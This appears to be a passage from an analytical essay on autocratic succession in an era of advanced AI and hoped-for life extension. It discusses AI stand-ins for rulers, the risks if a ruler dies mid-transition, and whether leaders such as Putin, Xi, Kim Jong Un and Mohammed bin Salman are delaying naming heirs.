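If the succession comes before advanced AI, the ruler's colleagues will have to manage it much as others have in the past, and the regime will probably survive. The bigger effect may come later, because the new leader would decide how the regime used the technology and would probably be younger than the man he replaced. Dyumin, for instance, is 54, and the same curve gives a man of that age an 82% chance of living to the end of 2040. An ordinary succession in the next few years could therefore bring in a leader who stays for a very long time, whatever the old ruler wanted.

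If advanced AI arrives before the ruler dies, he can test a stand-in himself, punish custodians who tamper with it and give it control of some armed machines while his officers still fear him. He may also get an early treatment for ageing. But advanced AI could weaken him before he has done any of this, by putting many people out of work or by giving a foreign enemy better weapons. His own AI staff might also become powerful enough to remove him. A ruler who is alive in 2035 may therefore no longer be in office.

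The most dangerous time for a ruler to die is probably while the change to AI is under way. The AI stand-in might control part of the payroll and a few drone units, but officers would have had little practice obeying it. The people with the access codes could claim to speak for the dead ruler, and generals might fight over the data centre as earlier plotters fought over the radio station. Without a precedent, nobody could be confident about who would win. If the change runs from 2030 to 2035, a man who is now 74 has a one-in-four chance of dying during it. The risk is highest for rulers who are old enough to die within a few years but likely to live until the change begins.

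A regime could reduce that danger by keeping AI out of the chain of command until it had chosen the next leader. But its foreign rivals might not wait, and the ruler would have less reason to wait as he aged.

### Whether rulers are putting off naming an heir

An elderly ruler who hopes for a life-extending treatment has some extra reason not to name an heir, because an heir has less reason to be patient with a ruler who may live much longer. Hope alone does not require him to delay, since he could name an heir now and still take the treatment later.

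Waiting to name an heir can look like a small risk to a ruler. A 74-year-old who waits until the end of 2030 has a 17% chance of dying without an heir. If dying without one makes the regime ten percentage points more likely to collapse, waiting adds about 1.7 points to its total risk. If an heir would add half a point to the risk of a coup each year, naming one now would add about two points over the same four years. With these illustrative figures, he would slightly prefer to wait, even without considering AI.

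This makes it hard to show that technology has influenced any ruler's choice, and there seems to be no good evidence that it has. FPRI attributes Putin's lack of an heir to the danger of giving a subordinate too much power, and researchers quoted by Infobae explain Xi's the same way. Neither explanation involves AI or longer life. The timing also counts against technology as a cause. Putin, Lukashenko and Biya had each ruled for decades without a settled heir before language models became widely known in late 2022, and China had abolished its presidential term limit in 2018.

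The closest thing to evidence is Putin and Xi's conversation in Beijing about living to 150, but neither man mentioned succession. Better evidence would be a ruler cancelling a succession plan after his doctors promised him more time, or an official reporting that the ruler gave that reason in private. An official's report that a ruler was training a persona model on his secret decisions would also be important, though the ruler might want the model only as an adviser.

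Kim Jong Un seems to be preparing a successor already, though he is young enough to have a good chance of seeing a treatment for ageing. South Korea's intelligence service believes he is grooming his teenage daughter to succeed him. He may be less confident about his health than average survival rates for men his age would suggest, or he may want officials to get used to the idea of the family staying in power.

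Mohammed bin Salman will face a similar choice when his father dies. As king he would be expected to name a crown prince. If he left the post empty, observers might suspect that he was counting on a very long life, since he chairs a foundation that funds research on healthy ageing. But a 2017 change to the kingdom's basic law prevents any king after the founder's sons from choosing a crown prince from his own branch of the family, so he might instead be waiting to change the law and appoint one of his sons.
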